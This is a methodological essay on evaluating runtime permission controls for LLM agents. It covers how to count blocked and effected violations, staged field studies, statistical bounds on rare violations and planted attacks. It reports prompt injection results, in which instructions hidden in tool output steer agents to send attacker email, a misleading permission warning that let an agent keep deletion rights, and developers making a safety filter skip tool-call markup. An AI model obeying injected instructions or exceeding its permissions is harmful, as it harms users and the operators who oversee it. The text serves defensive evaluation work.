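A study has to define when a forbidden effect has happened. Khan uses the point after which the tool can't take the action back, such as when it sends the request that captures a payment or hands over an email for delivery. By this definition, a refund that is waiting for a supervisor hasn't happened. Zhou and Zhang want evaluations to separate blocked attempts, violations that took effect, and permitted plans that the control wrongly rejected. If a study counted only wrong payments, a month with 40 blocked refunds and no wrong payments would look the same as a month with no attempts.

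An evaluation's result can depend heavily on who writes the forbidden cases. Sidik and Rokach tested AgentWarden on 100 adversarial tasks of their own, and none of the attacks succeeded. They also ran 949 attack cases from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark that another team wrote, and those attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it. They explain that AgentDojo plants instructions in the data that tools return, whereas AgentWarden limits which tools the agent may call. An agent that may send email can still send the attacker's email. Both results may be correct, but a developer who read only the first would expect far more protection than the second supports.

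AgentWarden blocked about 117 calls in a run of 500 tasks, and roughly 22 of those were harmless file writes. Nearly a fifth of its blocks were therefore mistakes, which can't be seen from the block count alone.

For legitimate work, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* recommends measuring safe task completion in deployments, as well as whether each action follows the rules. On the support desk, a ticket would count as safely completed only if the agent solved the customer's problem without breaking any rules.

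Some tasks have no permitted solution, and the study needs to score them separately. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) compared runs of simulated missions that differed only in enforcement. In 79 missions, no route to the goal complied with the rules, so a correct control had to let the mission fail. Similarly, if a shop ticket asks for a forbidden $700 refund, the agent should get full marks for declining it or passing it to a person. The tickets that do have a permitted solution show how much enforcement hinders legitimate work. In the simulation, enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

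The analysis should also allow for blocking to either raise or lower the success rate. Reddy and colleagues found with their airline gates that blocking can raise it when a forbidden action would have spoiled the task.

### Keeping it on

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed 14 policy layers in production systems, 11 of which used static policies defined before deployment. Such policies "age poorly" as an agent gets more tools, and a new tool may also lack a wrapper.

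The study should therefore repeat its coverage test several months later, on a date that the teams don't know in advance. It should also record every exception and widened rule, because a team that raises its refund ceiling to $50,000 still has a control in enforce mode, but that control may block few refunds. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessada-Vial, 2026) describes a way to translate the configurations of LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI Agents SDK applications into a common format. Researchers could use it to compare a team's tools and policies from one month to the next. Quessada-Vial tested whether the translation preserves the information, but not whether any control blocks the right actions.

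A setting on a screen is weak evidence that a control is working. At PayPal, if a policy update fails, the gateway keeps enforcing the last good version, so an administrator may have saved a new rule that isn't yet in force. Wu recorded ten silent failures while developing the output checker, including an enforcing mode that did nothing. The follow-up should therefore include a test action that the control has to deny.

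Michael and Roesner used a similar method on commercial agents. They set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account, tried the same tasks under every permission setting, then revoked the permission and tried again. If a result surprised them, they repeated the test in a fresh session. In these tests, they found a misleading warning in Claude Cowork. It implied that starting a new task would end a permission to delete files, but when they restarted the old task, it still had the permission.

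### A staged study

Several teams acknowledge gaps in their testing. Jin and colleagues leave measuring Agentao's enforcement accuracy, overhead, compatibility at scale and effect on task success to future work. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which screens prompts before they reach a coding agent's model, wrongly blocked 3.0% of harmless prompts on a fixed test set, but leaves studies with security practitioners and production-scale traffic for later. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) includes neither deployment tools nor an integration with a particular agent framework. Khan says the SoundGate study doesn't measure how often its failures happen in production.

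A study to fill these gaps could have five stages. People with no stake in the control would recruit teams that already run an agent application with real users.

1. Baseline: for a month, the researchers collect service and system records without the control, to learn how often forbidden effects happen and how many tasks the agents complete.
2. Integration: each team installs the control and writes its own policy, using only the help that any customer would get.
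3. Observe mode: the team reviews would-be denials and corrects its policy, while the researchers compare the log with the outside records.
4. Enforcement: chance decides which tickets or teams get it first.
5. Follow-up: the researchers step back, and return after six months to repeat the tests.

For the fourth stage, software could randomly assign each new ticket to observe or enforce mode, so that both groups have the same customers, policy and model. This works badly if tickets affect one another. A large refund on an observe-mode ticket might use up the day's refund limit, and the control would block a proper refund on an enforce-mode ticket. Teams with such shared limits should switch all their tickets to enforce mode together, with researchers choosing the order of the teams at random. If five of 20 teams switch every two weeks, the study can compare, within the same week, teams that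 have switched with teams that are still waiting. A holiday sale or a new model release would then affect both groups.

Some actions, such as sending the whole customer table to a stranger, must be blocked even in the observe-mode group, because no shop would allow them for the sake of a fair comparison.

The researchers should write down their rules before they see the results, since the people who run such a study often want the control to succeed. When moving the output checker from recording to enforcement, Wu set the criteria for the switch before reading the recorded data, and the rules of analysis before enforcement began. The first recorded run revealed a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed, and the next 26 days were clean. In 12 days of enforcement, the checker flagged nothing, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, was undefined. Wu reported it that way, as the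 rules required, instead of presenting the quiet period as a success. Wu's study is a precedent only for this procedure, because the checker examines what an agent writes, not what it is permitted to do, and Wu both built and evaluated it.

#### Teams that give up

Abandoned integrations have to stay in the results. Suppose 40 teams join, 10 never get the control working, and 6 go back to observe mode after a week of complaints. In the other 24 applications, the control stops 98% of forbidden attempts. If all 40 teams have equally many attempts, and nothing stops them in the other 16 applications, the control prevents

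$$0.98 \times \frac{24}{40} \approx 59\%$$

of them overall. Both numbers are worth reporting. The 98% describes what a team can expect once everything works, and the 59% describes what happens when 40 teams try to adopt the control. A study that dropped the 16 teams would report the first number as if it were the second.

### How many teams, and how many runs?

Suppose every run has the same chance $p$ of ending in a forbidden effect, and the runs are independent. The chance that all $n$ runs are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

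$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 runs produce no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%, so the data can't rule out one forbidden effect in every 100 runs.

Runs from the same team aren't independent, however. They share a policy, a codebase and a set of tools. If the shop forgot to wrap its gift-card tool, every gift-card refund bypasses the control, and the fiftieth one adds little to what the first one revealed. Statisticians describe this with a within-team correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if runs from one team are no more alike than runs from different teams and 1 if they all turn out the same. For $k$ teams with $m$ runs each, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is roughly

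$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If 20 teams each complete 50 runs, with a correlation of 0.1 between runs within each team, the divisor is $1 + 49 \times 0.1 = 5.9$, so the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 170 independent runs. If all 1,000 are clean, the upper bound is about 1.8%, compared with 0.3% if the runs were independent.

| Teams | Runs per team | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound if all are clean |
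|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 170 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 196 | 1.5% |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 294 | 1.0% |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 339 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 | 0.6% |

Collecting ten times as many runs from the same 20 teams barely improves the bound. As $m$ grows, the equivalent number of independent runs approaches $k/\rho$, which is 200 here, so 20 teams can never provide more information than 200 independent runs. Doubling the number of teams and halving the runs per team lowers the bound to 1.0% with the same total number of runs. Recruiting a team costs far more than running another ticket, so researchers will be tempted to use fewer teams and more runs per team.

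The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a study without violations can't estimate it from them. At 0.3, the same 1,000 runs would be worth only about 64, and the bound would be 4.7%. The formula is also rough for rare events that cluster in a few teams. It helps to count teams as well as runs. If none of 20 teams has a forbidden effect during the study, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar teams that would have one is

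$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%.$$

So the study could be perfectly clean and still be compatible with one shop in seven having a hole in its control.

The same problem arises when an evaluation repeats a small set of tasks, because runs of the same task may be correlated. Khan notes that if an event never occurs in roughly 1,000 runs, its rate is below about 0.4%. The example is DeepSeek V4 Flash, which never requested a sensitive action and a harmless look-up together in 975 runs of ten tasks. The 0.4% bound is reasonable for those ten tasks, but if runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.1, the bound for tasks in general is about 3.3%.

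#### Measuring the effect on ordinary work

An evaluation can measure how much access limits hinder legitimate work by comparing success rates with and without them, but chance can easily hide a small difference. Khan ran 20 retail episodes from τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, with SoundGate and 20 without it. GPT-4o was the agent, and the test software approved every write immediately. SoundGate refused none of the 20 writes, but outcomes still differed on eight episodes, with five going better without the gate and three with it. Khan attributes this to randomness in the models, which seems right, since the gate hadn't blocked anything.

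If 40% of tasks change their outcome by chance when the agent repeats them, the 95% margin of error for the difference in task success over $n$ pairs of runs is about $1.96\sqrt{0.4/n}$. A study needs about 615 pairs to measure the difference to within 5 percentage points. With 20 pairs, the margin is 28 points. Twenty episodes were enough to show that the gate let legitimate writes through, but not that task success was unaffected, and Khan calls them only a first signal.

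### Rare violations in live systems

Waiting for violations may take too long. If an agent attempts a forbidden refund on one ticket in 1,000, a shop with no control has a 37% chance of handling 1,000 tickets without a violation. At that rate, a month without violations in enforce mode would be very little evidence that the control works.

The researchers can plant attempts instead, as long as they report them separately. They can then estimate the rate of attempts from ordinary tickets and the share that the control misses from the planted attempts. In the shop's month of observe mode, the agent broke the policy on 40 of 2,000 tickets, or 20 per 1,000. If the control misses at most 1% of planted attempts, the shop can expect at most 0.2 forbidden effects per 1,000 tickets. This holds only if the planted attempts are like the real ones. For example, a test set of single $5,000 refunds would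 not show whether the control catches two $300 refunds on the same ticket.

An evaluation that hides an instruction in a ticket tests the agent and the control together, because the agent may refuse before the control has anything to block. Of Sidik and Rokach's 100 adversarial tasks, the model refused 54 and AgentWarden blocked 38, so more than half never tested the control. Evaluators can test the control alone by sending a forbidden tool call without going through the model.

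The researchers can also inject other faults, as Zhou and Zhang recommend, such as withdrawing a permission halfway through a task. Most of these are safe to inject in a copy of the application with test accounts. But the copy may differ from the live system in ways that matter. For example, it may lack the old accounting script, and therefore the second payment key.

Some tests therefore have to run on the live system, with limits on the possible damage. The researchers could open accounts as ordinary customers, buy cheap items, and use email addresses they control. The shop could set the refund ceiling for those accounts at $5, so that a $6 refund would violate it and a missed violation would cost only $6. Invented customer records can stand in for private data, so that a leak harms nobody. An approval rule at the payment company could hold any large refund that got past the control. The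 shop's manager should agree to the schedule and be able to stop the test at any time. The supervisor who answers the approval prompts shouldn't know which tickets are planted, since people are likely to read more carefully when they expect a test.

### Private records, skilled volunteers and helpful authors

Because a shop can't simply hand its customers' tickets and payment records to researchers, the study could supply a program that runs on the shop's own computers, compares the control's log with the outside records, and releases only counts. Someone under a confidentiality agreement could check a random sample of mismatches there. The published results would then rest on labels that other researchers can't inspect. The study could partly make up for this by also having every team's agent handle the same set of invented tickets, which anyone could read.

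Teams that volunteer for a security study are probably better at security than most, and may have tidier code with fewer forgotten scripts. Researchers can reduce this bias by drawing teams at random from a list, such as a hosting company's customers, and paying them to take part. They should report how many teams declined and, where possible, how those teams differ from the ones that took part. An average integration time would be misleading if experienced teams finish in a day and the others take two weeks.

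Help from the people who built a control is harder to exclude than it sounds, because they fix problems as they find them. When Sidik and Rokach connected AgentWarden to Hermes, which writes its tool calls as marked-up text, an optional safety filter classified the markup as violent crime. They changed their code so that the filter skips replies containing this markup. An outside developer would have had to work out why the filter misclassified a request to read a file, and might well have switched it off.

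A study should fix the version of the control at the start and log every contact between the teams and the people who built it. If a serious bug forces an update, the study should report the results from before and after the update separately. Banning all help would be unrealistic because vendors do support their customers. Instead, the researchers could randomly assign half of the teams to receive only documentation and the other half to receive ordinary paid support. The difference between the two groups would measure how much the control's success depends on help from its builders.
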